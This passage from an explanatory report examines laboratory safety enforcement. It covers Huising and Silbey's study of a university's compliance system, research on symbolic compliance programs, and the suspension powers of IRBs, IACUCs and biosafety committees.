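The third practice, "integrating pluralistic accounts", meant fitting the conflicting stories together. The alchemy was partly real. One old building had once treated its own wastewater, so the specialists had allowed more down its sinks. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips, which neutralize acid, and pipes from older buildings led to them. Forty years of renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists had moved between buildings, kept their habits and taught them to their students. The specialists had adjusted their advice to each building's plumbing without explaining why,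 so a habit that was correct in one building could break the rules in the next.

The coordinators finally settled for a good-enough rule, a "pragmatic accommodation". They wanted a single standard that they could explain, and the university made the specialists produce one. The resulting sticker, placed above laboratory sinks, listed 11 categories of substances people could pour down the drain. Everything else had to go into bottles for a waste contractor. The coordinators still planned to make exceptions where local conditions justified them, such as in laboratories with working treatment tanks.

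The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would create unnecessary waste by sending harmless liquids to the contractor. They were probably right on both points. The coordinators agreed that the list was imperfect but expected a simple, cautious rule to improve compliance overall. Their expectation remains a reasonable guess, because Huising and Silbey do not report what scientists poured away before and after the sticker was introduced.

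The flexible process ended, a little surprisingly, in a fixed rule. The coordinators had used their flexibility to find out what the rule should be, and a new student could then follow it without knowing anything about the plumbing.

### Pressure, time and room to act

Huising and Silbey name three conditions they consider necessary but not sufficient for relational regulation, one of which is external pressure. The coordinators knew that the EPA would return to check the system. The agency returned in the seventh year after the decree and declared the university compliant. It acknowledged that people did not always follow every rule, but was satisfied that the university could now detect violations and respond.

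The coordinators also had time to study the pipes. Their job description gave them wide responsibilities but only three scheduled duties: an annual meeting of laboratory safety representatives, inspections twice a year, and a monthly university-wide meeting.

The last condition is macromanagement, Huising and Silbey's term for managers leaving their staff alone. The coordinators decided most of the details of their own work and sought advice from other universities, hospitals and companies. Because their academic departments backed them, they were not afraid to argue with the leaders of the safety office.

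Evidence from one university cannot show that all three conditions are necessary, because there is no comparison with a place that lacked one of them. Still, the coordinators probably could not have traced the plumbing on a full schedule. The external pressure also made up for some of their weakness in dealing with professors.

Managers can easily destroy these conditions by accident. Eastern's senior administrators noticed that some coordinators were outstanding but attributed this to individual talent, without recognizing how much the coordinators depended on one another. A manager who made the same mistake might well cut the weekly meetings to save time. Some coordinators never joined in, and some of those left within months.

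There is also little evidence that this way of working is common. In *Accountability infrastructures*, a 2021 review of research on compliance inside organizations, Huising and Silbey found many studies in which staff worked out problems by talking to one another, but far fewer in which organizations openly adapted rules to local conditions or experimented with solutions. They attribute this partly to outside bodies, which expect an organization to present one stable account of how it complies. An organization that honestly tells an auditor it tried something and changed it is therefore taking a risk.

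### Authority from menial work

Coordinators were new to the university, but the specialists had been dealing with the same scientists for decades. Huising compared the health physicists and biosafety officers in 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw. The two groups had similar qualifications and formal powers, but they divided up their work differently:

| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
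|---|---|---|
| Waste, supplies and equipment checks | Did this work themselves | Left it to contractors, facilities staff and laboratory technicians |
| Presence in laboratories | At least every two weeks | Mostly annual inspections and training |
| Complaints from researchers | 7 | 13 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 0 | 11 |

Huising argues that the health physicists gained authority from "scut work", a medical term for menial tasks that a less qualified person could do. This work gave them a reason to be in the laboratories, where they learned how people worked and could do them favors. When a demanding professor lost space during a renovation, for example, the health physicists lent him their basement laboratory and moved his equipment into it. In return, he told one of them a great deal about his department and its faculty.

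Regular visits also let the health physicists correct people in private. One found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, and the researcher blamed the training. He listened, told her to fix the mistake, left her the right container and arranged for the whole laboratory to repeat the training within a week, and no manager heard about it. The biosafety officers formally reprimanded researchers for similar mistakes after their annual inspections. Those researchers, who were confused about the disposal rules, took the matter to managers.

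The health physicists and the biosafety officers both required people to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers hated it. One researcher said it would mean getting up to close doors about 40 times a day. The health physicists let people grumble, agreed that the rule was a nuisance, and kept reminding them. One health physicist came back over the next two days to put his head around the door and wave. The biosafety officers mentioned their rule once a year and did not know how unpopular it was. When the coordinators asked which regulation required closed doors, the biosafety officers admitted that none did and that they had relied on their professional judgment. The university dropped the biosafety officers' rule and replaced the signs.

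The health physicists gave up status to gain influence. One faculty member introduced a health physicist to his laboratory as someone who had come to talk about "some bullshit". The biosafety officers wore office clothes and hoped that scientists would see them as peers, but the scientists did not.

Huising's comparison is unusually good for a study of this kind because the same researchers dealt with both groups. However, it measures complaints and provides little evidence about safety. Before the new management system, neither group's approach had led to more recorded accidents. The materials may also explain part of the difference. Huising considers the known risks comparable, but a Geiger counter can settle an argument about contamination immediately, and a biosafety officer often has no equivalent.

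Keeping problems inside the laboratory is good for trust, but it can also hide patterns from the university. One health physicist explained that if you fix what you find, "no one complains, there is no record". If ten laboratories put needles in the wrong container and someone quietly corrects each of them, the university may never learn that its training is bad.

### How the biosafety officers lost control

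Managers at Eastern wanted to rely less on specialists, but only the specialists could explain their work, and they had good reason not to. *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* (Huising, 2014) describes how the managers and others got around this by relabeling long-standing practices as problems, one at a time, even though most had worked well. People outside the specialty could then question each practice.

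Eleven complaints from researchers about the biosafety officers reached managers, including the question about drains. Managers typically responded by making the officers write down their procedures, which a department could then oversee without them. The sticker above the sink was a success for the coordinators, but it was also part of the biosafety officers' loss of control. Managers even took the disposal of biological needles and broken glass away from the officers and gave it to the health physicists, along with extra staff and money.

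Internal enforcers who can lose work because of complaints have a strong reason to keep scientists happy, including scientists who are doing something dangerous. But the complaints were often fair. The closed-door rule had no specific legal basis, and the disposal instructions were unclear. If nobody had been able to challenge the enforcers, they might have kept both.

### The written ladder

The consent decree also required Eastern to describe the possible consequences of departing from its safety procedures. According to Huising and Silbey, the first version was two pages long. The final one, called the "Corrective Actions and Consequences Framework", ran to 12 pages and took hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's attorney, safety staff, and laboratory managers and faculty. Qualifications and guiding principles made up much of the difference. It sorted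 incidents into three levels:

| Level | What counts | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unintentional, isolated lapse that causes no harm and poses no immediate risk | Discussion or an oral warning; help from the coordinator or the department's safety committee; retraining; a new protocol |
| Moderately serious | An unintentional failure that is repeated or systemic to a limited extent, or an isolated incident that poses a moderate immediate risk | Oral or written warning; peer review; a written plan and follow-up inspection; suspension of the activity until the plan is ready or complete |
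| Very serious | A persistent or extensive failure, or an isolated incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | Peer review and a written plan; appearance before a university committee; limits on buying or using hazardous materials; suspension of funds or of permission to operate; closure of the laboratory; personnel action up to dismissal |

On paper this is a good set of graded sanctions, with the middle steps that many safety offices lack. In DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, an annotated discussion of Huising and Silbey's study by laboratory safety workers, one participant saw nothing between an "innocuous notice" and shutting down a laboratory. Between those two, Eastern could restrict a PI's purchases of chemicals. It could also start near the top when an incident was dangerous or deliberate, which answers Baldwin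 and Black's objection to climbing one step at a time.

The framework's first principle was that no incident carried a "mandatory sentence". The sanction depended on the circumstances, including the harm done or risked, how often such incidents happened, whether this one was deliberate, and how much control the person, rather than the institution, had over it. Each department would build up its own "common law" of what counted as minor or serious, and safety staff would try to keep these judgments consistent across departments.

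Responsive regulation needs this kind of discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite gave it to an enforcer, but Eastern had the safety committee of the scientist's own department classify incidents. The university's attorney worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule".

She also edited the text of the committee that was drafting the framework, mostly for grammar, and the members were so offended that they stopped participating for a long while. They wanted complete minutes and recorded votes before they would continue. These scientists and their representatives had agreed to write sanctions for themselves, and they paid close attention to the wording.

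### Where it fails as a pyramid

People using an enforcement pyramid have to distinguish a first lapse from a fifth. Eastern kept no written record of minor incidents unless they came up in an official inspection, and it left the weekly checks by each laboratory's own safety representative out of the database. Scientists had feared that the system would add up small lapses and escalate them automatically. One committee member saw that giving in to this fear meant a person could get five oral warnings from five people for the same thing and never have to fix it. About half of those present said they spent most of their time on chronic problems.

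Scholz's model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose safety staff remember a laboratory's last evasion with probability q, and otherwise treat the laboratory as if it had complied. The expected punishment in the next round is then multiplied by q, so the conditions for compliance apply to d × q instead of d. With the payoffs used earlier, d × q must be at least 2/3, so a laboratory with a d of 0.8 complies consistently only if q is at least 0.83. If two officers are equally likely to notice a lapse and never share what they find, q is 1/2, and a laboratory that cares only about its own costs will evade at least some of the time, however much it values the future.

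Staff can partly make up for missing records by talking. The health physicists shared what Huising calls a verbal dossier on each laboratory and knew which ones needed watching. The twice-yearly inspections also produced written findings, which would show if a fume hood failed twice in a row. But a dossier that exists only in conversation is poor evidence for a committee deciding whether to suspend someone's research. Silbey and Agrawal (2011), in *The illusion of accountability*, observed a similar conflict over two years as a university built a database of laboratory hazards. They concluded that the desire for information and the fear of its misuse together defeated the database's purpose.

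Cases that did move up the ladder could end up back with the scientists. A facilities coordinator in one research center described the process to the drafting committee as repeated visits to a PI who keeps answering "don't bother me". The laboratory's safety representative tries first, followed by the departmental coordinator and then the department head. If the PI still won't listen, the case goes to the department's safety committee, which the facilities coordinator called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey think he was being ironic, because its members were faculty who did not want to be bothered either. A graduate student in the DCHAS discussion had a similar problem with the usual advice to tell the head of department, who worked across the hall, had seen the laboratory and had already chosen to ignore its condition.

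The head of radiation protection recalled only three cases in more than 25 years that went past this point to the university-wide level. In one of them, a scientist had intentionally broken the rules and, he said, "foolishly put it in an email". The university's president recommended dismissal.

The three cases happened before the new framework existed, and a pyramid is supposed to be narrow at the top, so their small number does not by itself show that the ladder failed. But as with the benign big guns, rare use of the top sanctions does not prove that people feared them. At Eastern, some cases probably stalled in the departments, since the drafting committee struggled for years just to get professors' attention. The email also suggests that luck played a large part, because intent is one factor that makes an incident very serious, and few people put it in writing.

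Basbug and colleagues found that the threat of closure can work on scientists, but closing a laboratory also harms the wrong people. Participants in the DCHAS discussion pointed out that a tenured professor still gets paid during a closure, while graduate students lose research time. A dean who hesitates to close a laboratory may be thinking of the students as well as the professor's grants.

Escalating against a PI is pointless when the PI cannot fix the problem. Many of the recurring violations inspectors found involved overcrowding, eyewash stations or broken fume hoods. Repairs depended on the facilities department, which was notoriously behind in its work, and scientists complained that its staff had a "don't bother me" attitude of their own. The framework took a person's degree of control into account, but it contained no ladder for the facilities department.

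### A practice audit and the question of safety

Before the audit that would certify compliance with the consent decree, the safety staff held a practice audit. They chose "bad actors" for the interviews, both to see how badly they would do and to reduce the odds that the official auditors would pick them later. The head of radiation protection hoped for a good result, but not one so good that long-term change would stop. He said some colleagues wanted the same thing for a less noble reason: a poor result would bring them more resources.

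The audit found full compliance, in the sense that the university had a well-designed system. It also found that many faculty members and some administrators did not know the system well, even after staff had gone from office to office to have professors sign a statement that they had read their responsibilities.

The gaming weakens the best outside evidence that Eastern's system worked. It also shows that the safety staff had a conflict of interest that a government inspector does not have. They enforced the rules in laboratories, but the auditors were examining them too, and they behaved much as a laboratory might before an inspection.

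Huising and Silbey conclude that holding scientists accountable may be an illusion, but that laboratories became safer anyway. The safety representatives, coordinators and specialists around the unresponsive scientists noticed problems and got them corrected. This is plausible for many hazards. For example, a coordinator can get a student to label a bottle of waste even if the professor doesn't care.

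It is less convincing for hazards that depend on the professor's own decisions. At Texas Tech, the danger came from how much explosive two students chose to make, and a coordinator visiting to check labels would probably not have found out in time. Support staff may also make professors less responsible by sparing them the consequences of ignoring the rules. Eastern's attorney saw this risk and told the committee that it could assign helpers to PIs but must not relieve the PIs of their duties.

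The study also has no figures on injuries or exposures before and after the change. Because Eastern had a clean environmental record when the EPA arrived, even a spotless record afterward would prove little. Huising and Silbey base the improvement they describe on what they saw and heard over six years. This is good evidence about how people behaved but weaker evidence about how many accidents they avoided.

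Huising and Silbey chose Eastern because it was a favorable case. Its leaders believed in environmental protection and spent heavily on it, the safety office had more than 50 staff, and a federal agency was going to check the results. The coordinators' success may therefore be hard to repeat at a poorer university that is not under a decree. The ladder's failures probably apply more widely, because a university with less money and commitment is unlikely to agree to write down a minor warning if Eastern could not.

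## Compliance structures that exist for show

Eastern passed its practice audit although many professors barely knew its safety system. An organization can go further and adopt offices, policies and records that signal compliance without changing what anyone does. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance. An enforcer who can't tell it from real compliance won't know when to escalate.

### How a form becomes the law

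In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) explains how such structures spread and gain legal force, using American law against workplace discrimination as her case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it leaves them to work out how to comply.

An employer that wants visible evidence of compliance appoints an equal opportunity officer, writes a policy and sets up a complaints procedure. Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants spread these measures from one employer to the next. They have an interest in making the legal risk sound large and their own remedy sound necessary. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, mentions personnel managers who received up to 30 brochures a week from diversity specialists.

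The meaning of the law begins to change inside the organization. The people who handle complaints tend to treat a charge of discrimination as a personality clash or bad management, which they can smooth over without asking whether anyone broke the law. Employees who see a complaints procedure may assume that they have been treated fairly and never sue. If someone does sue, the judge has to decide whether the employer behaved reasonably, and the obvious comparison is with what other employers do, so employers' own idea of compliance becomes part of the law.

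Court decisions that Krawiec collected illustrate the last step. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. The Court never held that a written policy was enough. But in a 2002 case from Tennessee, an appeals court accepted the defense because the employer had a policy, a complaints procedure that the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In another case, a supermarket employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court refused to treat the company as knowing about the harassment because she had not used the channels named in its policy.

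Other courts found such programs inadequate, so judges do not always defer. Safety law is also often more specific than discrimination law. A rule requiring 18 inches of clear space, for example, leaves little to interpret. But a duty to store chemicals "appropriately", like the one in Eastern's guidance, gives an organization the same freedom to decide what counts as compliance.

### Pretending and going through the motions

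Krawiec calls compliance for show "cosmetic compliance." In several areas of American law, a company faces less liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. The outward signs of such a program are easy to copy, and a court can hardly judge after an offence how well the program had been working. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a program as a kind of insurance and carry on. An honest company has to buy one too, because some employee will eventually break the law and the penalty will be harsher without a program.

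Fear of the courts can also lead companies to remove the content of a program. In one lawsuit, a consultant had asked managers at a grocery chain for examples of stereotypes, and the court admitted their answers as evidence. Advisers later told companies to hold "jury worthy" diversity training in which nobody discussed prejudices or stereotypes.

Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of compliance program that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that such programs deterred lawbreaking. In one, companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers suspected that some companies were using the programs to hide their managers' involvement. But a bad record may just as well have prompted a company to adopt a program, so the correlation is weak evidence of bad faith.

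People can also follow a rule sincerely and lose sight of its purpose. *Regulating Aged Care* uses the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of ritualism, accepting the official means to a goal while losing all focus on the goal. Inspectors had told one American nursing home to put goals in its residents' care plans. The staff wrote that one resident would keep food out of her purse on three days out of seven, and that another would control his "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day. Meanwhile, residents had been getting their evening sleeping pills at eight in the morning for three weeks, and a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets in advance.

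The inspectors had become ritualistic too. They were at the nursing home because a paramedic had complained that two nurses stood by while a patient died of a cardiac arrest. They thought the home should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer had recently given them a punishing time over another home and they did not want to go through it again.

### What an enforcer rewards by reading the files

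Suppose a safety office judges laboratories entirely by their records. It is flexible with those whose records are in order and strict with the rest. If good records cost a laboratory 1 unit per round, and the other payoffs are those used earlier for Scholz's game, then once the office has settled on its response each laboratory earns:

| | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Works safely | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
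| Works unsafely | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 |

A laboratory does best by working unsafely and keeping good records, and worst by working safely and neglecting its records. Caring about the future does not help, because the office never learns about the unsafe work and so never punishes it. Harsher sanctions do not help either. They make good records more valuable, but a laboratory that already has good records still gains 2 units by working unsafely.

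The office also sees no reason to escalate, because its files get more complete every year and persuasion appears to be working. Nearly all its cases end at the base of the pyramid, which looks like success to outsiders.

Even an enforcer that isn't naive can end up with compliance programs that exist for show. *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006) reports that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission received 48,724 complaints and inquiries in the 2003–2004 financial year, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. A regulator with that workload needs companies to police themselves. When the commission settled a case, it almost always required the company to set up a compliance program, and checking that a program exists is much easier than checking that it works.

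### When internal structures change conduct

Parker and Nielsen used their survey of 999 large Australian firms to find out what the programs contained. They asked about 21 specific elements, including these:

| Element | Firms that had it |
|---|---|
| A clear system for handling customers' complaints | 91% |
| A written policy on complying with competition and consumer law | 45% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
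| Systematic outside audits to look for violations | 17% |
| Compliance among employees' performance indicators | 13% |
| An employee disciplined for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Nearly half the firms had a quarter or fewer of the compliance program elements, and only 6.3 percent had more than three-quarters. Most had a complaints system, which a business would want anyway. The elements that could get an employee into trouble were the rarest. A firm may have disciplined nobody because nobody broke the rules, but most of these firms did little to find out whether anyone had. Parker and Nielsen call the programs partial, symbolic and half-hearted. Lawyers they interviewed complained that clients would pay for "talking heads" to give training but not for an audit.

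Firms that the commission had investigated in the previous six years had more of every kind of element except complaints handling. This suggests that enforcement leads firms to build more structures, but not that the structures work. Firms with more elements also reported doing more in practice to manage compliance. However, one person at each firm usually answered both sets of questions, and someone who has just reported many procedures may be reluctant to admit that the firm does nothing in practice.

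Appointing a better-qualified compliance officer may not solve this problem. In *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, Rosen, Parker and Nielsen (2012) used the same survey to test whether it mattered who was in charge of compliance, and found that it made little difference. Firms that put a lawyer in charge perceived more legal risk, which fits Edelman's account of the professions, and relied on manuals and training. Firms with a compliance specialist had fuller structures, but Rosen and colleagues still judged the structures in their data to be generally formal and probably symbolic.

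Jodi Short and Michael Toffel came closer to measuring actual conduct in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had formally committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were less likely to keep it.

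These results support Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep the threat in the background, as long as someone is monitoring the plants. The threat did not necessarily do the damage, because plants that volunteered without one may have been more willing to begin with. Either way, the results are a problem for a regulator that imposes compliance programs on offenders, because those programs deserve the least trust.

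Evidence from the AI industry is mostly about structures and the people who work with them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of how people in companies try to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. The review found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and more companies used toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But the people doing the work often lacked training and organizational support, and the tools often did not suit their products.

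This could be Edelman's pattern, in which the forms spread faster than the power to use them. It could also be that people in a young profession are still learning their jobs. The studies can't settle which, because 106 of them used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. They are far better evidence of what practitioners report than of whether products became safer. Deng and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, urge regulators to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance".

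### Telling substance from show

Australian courts ask whether a compliance program was substantial, actively implemented and successful. This is sensible, but an enforcer still has to find out.

One way to tell whether a safety office exists for show is to ask whether it changes decisions. An office that matters should be able to name experiments that were changed, delayed or cancelled because of its advice. The number of projects it reviewed is no substitute, since it could have approved them all unchanged. The changes also have to concern the hazard, because an office that mostly corrects the wording of forms could report many changes.

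The office must also be able to see raw information, such as inventories, incident logs and the work itself, and to talk to the people at the bench. Parker and Nielsen's criteria for a good program include checks on internal reports and a way to report problems to the top without going through line managers. At Texas Tech, for example, only the students could have revealed that they did not know about the PIs' limit on explosives. An office can test whether it detects problems by planting a fault, as the Australian drug company's quality manager did with his understrength samples.

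Finally, it helps to ask whether the office has ever won a dispute with a powerful person, since any safety officer can correct a first-year student. A single case in which the office made a well-funded PI stop, over the PI's objections, is better evidence of authority than a written policy granting it. The lack of such a case may be innocent, because people may give way before a dispute starts. Disputes the office lost are also informative. If it can describe several, it is at least willing to challenge people. An office that has had no disputes in years may not be looking hard for problems.

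If an enforcer puts these questions on a form, the answers will soon become paperwork too. Documents can also make a good office look bad. Eastern's health physicists left few records of the problems they fixed, so an outsider would have had to talk to the researchers to learn how much influence the physicists had.

### How a hollow structure can become real

Outside audits are supposed to solve this problem. Parker (2003), in *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits*, examined audits that Australian companies had agreed to after allegedly breaking the law, and asked whether they could assure regulators that a compliance program worked. She found that the audits were useful mainly as management reviews that led the companies to comply better, rather than as assurance for regulators.

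Other structures can become useful in the same way. Edelman accepts that a structure can be both symbolic and effective, and calls only the ineffective ones "merely symbolic." Eastern had coordinators because of a consent decree, but they became useful to the scientists. In the laboratory that Evans observed, scientists used a legally required radioactivity log to police one another.

Whether anyone uses a rule that management adopted for show depends partly on who works in the organization. Gray and Silbey found that people in organizations saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their dealings with the regulator were. Someone who sees the regulator as an ally can use such a rule. For example, a technician may not dare to call a PI careless, but can point out that the university's own policy forbids working alone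 with a particular chemical.

Speaking up takes some protection. Eastern's coordinators had it, but most students do not, and the supermarket employee complained to three managers without result. In Parker and Nielsen's survey, 43 percent of firms had written policies to encourage and protect whistleblowers, but a firm can adopt those for show too.

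## Committees that can suspend a research project

Many offices that oversee scientists can only send a letter or ask a dean to close the laboratory. Federal rules give IRBs, which review research on people, and IACUCs, which review research on animals, the intermediate option of suspending a project they have approved. An IBC, which reviews biological hazards, has this power only if its institution grants it.

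Suspension is a useful middle step in the enforcement pyramid because it stops one project and leaves the rest of the PI's work running. The committee also usually includes fellow scientists, who can judge a technical excuse better than an inspector working from a checklist. But when an IRB or IACUC suspends a project, the institution must report the suspension to the federal government, which gives the committee a reason not to suspend.

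### Who can stop what

An IRB can suspend or terminate its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or if the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants, according to *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The second ground requires no fault, so an IRB can stop a study without accusing anyone. It must promptly report its decision and reasons to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly identical rule for the research it regulates, except that the IRB reports to the FDA instead of a department or agency head.

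These rules don't specify who votes, what happens to participants or how research restarts, so institutions set their own procedures. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) has the IRB decide at a full meeting, but lets an IRB chair or a senior official act alone in some circumstances. Florida State University's *Suspension or Termination* covers safety checks on participants and notices to current and former participants. Under *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), from the University of Texas health center in Houston (UTHealth), requests to restart a study suspended over risk go to the next full IRB meeting. The IRB can restore its approval, add conditions or keep the study suspended.

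The rules for animal research are more exact. The Animal Welfare Act regulation in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* lets the committee suspend work that departs from the description the principal investigator provided and the committee approved, though the Act covers only some species. The Public Health Service, which includes NIH, has its own policy for the animal research it funds. As quoted in NIH's *Reporting Noncompliance*, this policy adds other grounds for suspension, such as violating the standard guide to laboratory animal care or the institution's written commitments to NIH.

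To suspend a project, both sets of rules require a majority vote of the members present at a meeting with a quorum. An official of the institution must then review the reasons with the committee, correct the problem and send the government a full explanation. Some institutions also let other people suspend work. At UC Davis, for example, the attending veterinarian can suspend animal work.

An IACUC must include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution, and no more than three of its members may come from the same administrative unit. This makes it harder for a department to protect its own scientists than it was at Eastern, where a committee from the scientist's own department classified incidents.

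IBCs have a much weaker basis for suspending research. The current guidelines, NIH (2024), list an IBC's functions, which include approving research, reviewing it periodically, and reporting significant problems and violations, but not suspending it. The guidelines let an institution add procedures and delegate other functions to its IBC, so any power to suspend comes from local policy. Boston University's *IBC Noncompliance Policy* (2022), for instance, charges the IBC with enforcing the NIH guidelines along with federal rules on bloodborne pathogens and select agents.

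At a determined university the difference may be small, because a PI cannot start or change most of the research the guidelines cover without the IBC's approval. But an IBC chair who tells a senior professor to stop cannot cite a federal rule that gives the committee that power, and a university that granted the power can withdraw it.

| | IRB | IACUC | IBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension in federal text | Breach of the IRB's requirements, or unexpected serious harm | Departure from the approved protocol or, under the Public Health Service policy, from animal care standards | None |
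| Who votes | Left to the institution | A majority at a meeting with a quorum | Left to the institution |
| Participants or animals | Left to the institution | NIH expects care to continue | Left to the institution |
| Who must be told | The investigator, institutional officials and the federal agency | NIH, the Department of Agriculture and federal funders, depending on the species and the funding | NIH, within 30 days of a significant violation, whether or not work stops |
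| How work resumes | Left to the institution | No set procedure, but officials cannot approve what the IACUC has not | Left to the institution |

The suspension rules for IRBs and IACUCs did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. In January 2026, NIH's *Notice on Update to Guidance on Prompt Reporting to OLAW* (2026) replaced 2005 guidance on the problems in animal research that institutions must report.

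IBCs may see larger changes. In August 2026 NIH proposed a new biosafety policy, partly to make IBCs more consistent with the other two committees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) still does not list suspension among IBC functions. The draft would tighten reporting by requiring an institution to notify NIH within 24 hours of any compliance violation, such as working without IBC approval, and later post the incident report on its website. Currently the public can get such reports through freedom of information requests, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). NIH took comments on the draft until October 19.

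### One protocol from violation to restart

In *Reportability of protocol suspensions*, a 2009 column in Lab Animal, Silverman presents an invented case that shows how the animal rules work. Hillary Banks, an outstanding but difficult researcher, studies hamsters. The IACUC has already warned her for disregarding her protocol and told her that another violation will lead to suspension, but she commits another.

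Banks admits the violation to the full committee and blames a technician, whom she has suspended for a week without pay. She says she has voluntarily stopped all animal work on the protocol. Because the university itself has not suspended the work, the chairman proposes to tell NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW), but not the Department of Agriculture (USDA) or the agency funding her work. Some members have lost patience with Banks and want to punish her.

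The journal asked specialists whether he was right, and they disagreed. Two from Thomas Jefferson University thought he was, since the Animal Welfare Act rules do not mention voluntary suspensions, but added that the committee might want to suspend Banks anyway because it had threatened to. A veterinarian at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital thought the university's report to the USDA had to include the violation, and wanted the committee to be tougher. OLAW and the USDA replied jointly that the chairman had acted appropriately. The USDA requires a report only when a committee suspends an activity or when a significant deficiency goes uncorrected. But if the Public Health Service funded the work, the university also had to tell the part of the agency that paid for it.

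If the committee had voted to suspend the protocol, the institution's official would have reviewed the case with the committee and sent explanations to OLAW, the USDA and any federal funder. Banks could not have charged unapproved animal work to her federal grant, but the hamsters would still have needed feeding. At the University of Maryland (2024), the PI has to find other money during a suspension, for example from the department, so a suspension can cost colleagues who did nothing wrong.

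Banks would have had to satisfy the committee to restart the project. The University of Maryland leaves reinstatement to the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC) and does not let the institution's official overrule it. This prevents a principal investigator from using a connection to an administrator to get around the committee. *Suspensions and Appeals of IACUC Decisions*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, does allow an appeal.

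NIH's sample report for institutions, also invented, describes how a PI could plausibly regain permission to buy animals after a violation. The PI had tried to make ground squirrels hibernate without the IACUC's approval, and some of them died. The PI wrote a letter of regret, explained the approval rules to the research staff and submitted an amendment describing the hibernation procedure. The IACUC would not let the laboratory buy more squirrels until the committee had approved the amendment and the plan to prevent a repeat. The report never calls this restriction a suspension.

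### When a pause replaces a suspension

Reporting makes a suspension more painful, but a harsher sanction can deter less if committees become reluctant to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a company's compliance head to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the compliance staff. Under the USDA's rules, the main trigger for a report is the committee's own action. A committee therefore attracts federal attention if it suspends Banks, but not if it accepts her offer to stop and the deficiency is corrected. The USDA justified this by saying that its inspectors would find other serious violations themselves. That is reasonable if the inspectors read the committee's records carefully, but the rule still gives the committee a reason to prefer a voluntary pause.

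OLAW's rules create less of this incentive. Institutions must report serious or continuing noncompliance even if no one suspends the work. They must also report any "other institutional intervention" that interrupts an activity because of noncompliance, so they cannot avoid reporting a suspension by calling it something else. Staff can also report concerns directly to OLAW, even anonymously, though NIH warns that it cannot guarantee them protection from their institution.

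Committees may also have less to fear from reporting a suspension to OLAW than they expect. NIH says that most questions are settled through dialogue, that OLAW closes the case once the institution has fixed the problem, and that severe action against a grant is rare. A committee may still worry about publicity, since the public can request the documents after a case closes.

Under responsive regulation, a voluntary pause can be the right response. If a PI discovers a mistake, stops work and asks for help, a formal suspension might discourage the PI from reporting the next one. Banks, however, had already received a warning and an ultimatum, so letting her choose her own penalty would show that the ultimatum meant little. She might also think she could end a pause she had started. The committee could accept the pause and vote that work may not resume without its approval, but that would look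 very much like a suspension.

Some institutions have formal alternatives to suspension. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Suspension or Termination of IRB-Approved Research and Administrative Hold* (2007) treats an administrative hold as a separate category from an IRB suspension. A study may have to pause when nobody has broken a rule, so having a separate category is not evidence of evasion. It becomes a problem if the committee uses it for violations that it would otherwise have to report as suspensions.

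Committees also have good reasons to suspend only part of a project. In another invented case from Lab Animal, a researcher performed unapproved surgery on nonhuman primates. He argued that stopping everything would invalidate the study. The animals would then have gone through their earlier procedures for nothing. His argument is self-serving but may be true, and Wadsworth, in *Suspend the surgeries*, thought the committee was right to consider it.

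These cases show that the incentive exists, but not how often committees act on it. NIH's reporting guidance gives no yearly totals for suspensions or noncompliance reports. Researchers could test whether committees act on the incentive by using federal records on species that both OLAW and the USDA cover. If OLAW's files contained many interruptions after violations and the USDA's contained few suspensions of the same projects, committees would probably be choosing actions that they do not have to report to the USDA. Even then, researchers could not tell from the files whether committees did so to avoid the report or because the PI had cooperated.

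### Committees that barely function

A committee's power to suspend research has little effect if the committee seldom meets. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 institutional biosafety committees for their minutes, which NIH required them to provide on request. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, many institutions declined, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State's committee had not met in about ten years, if ever.

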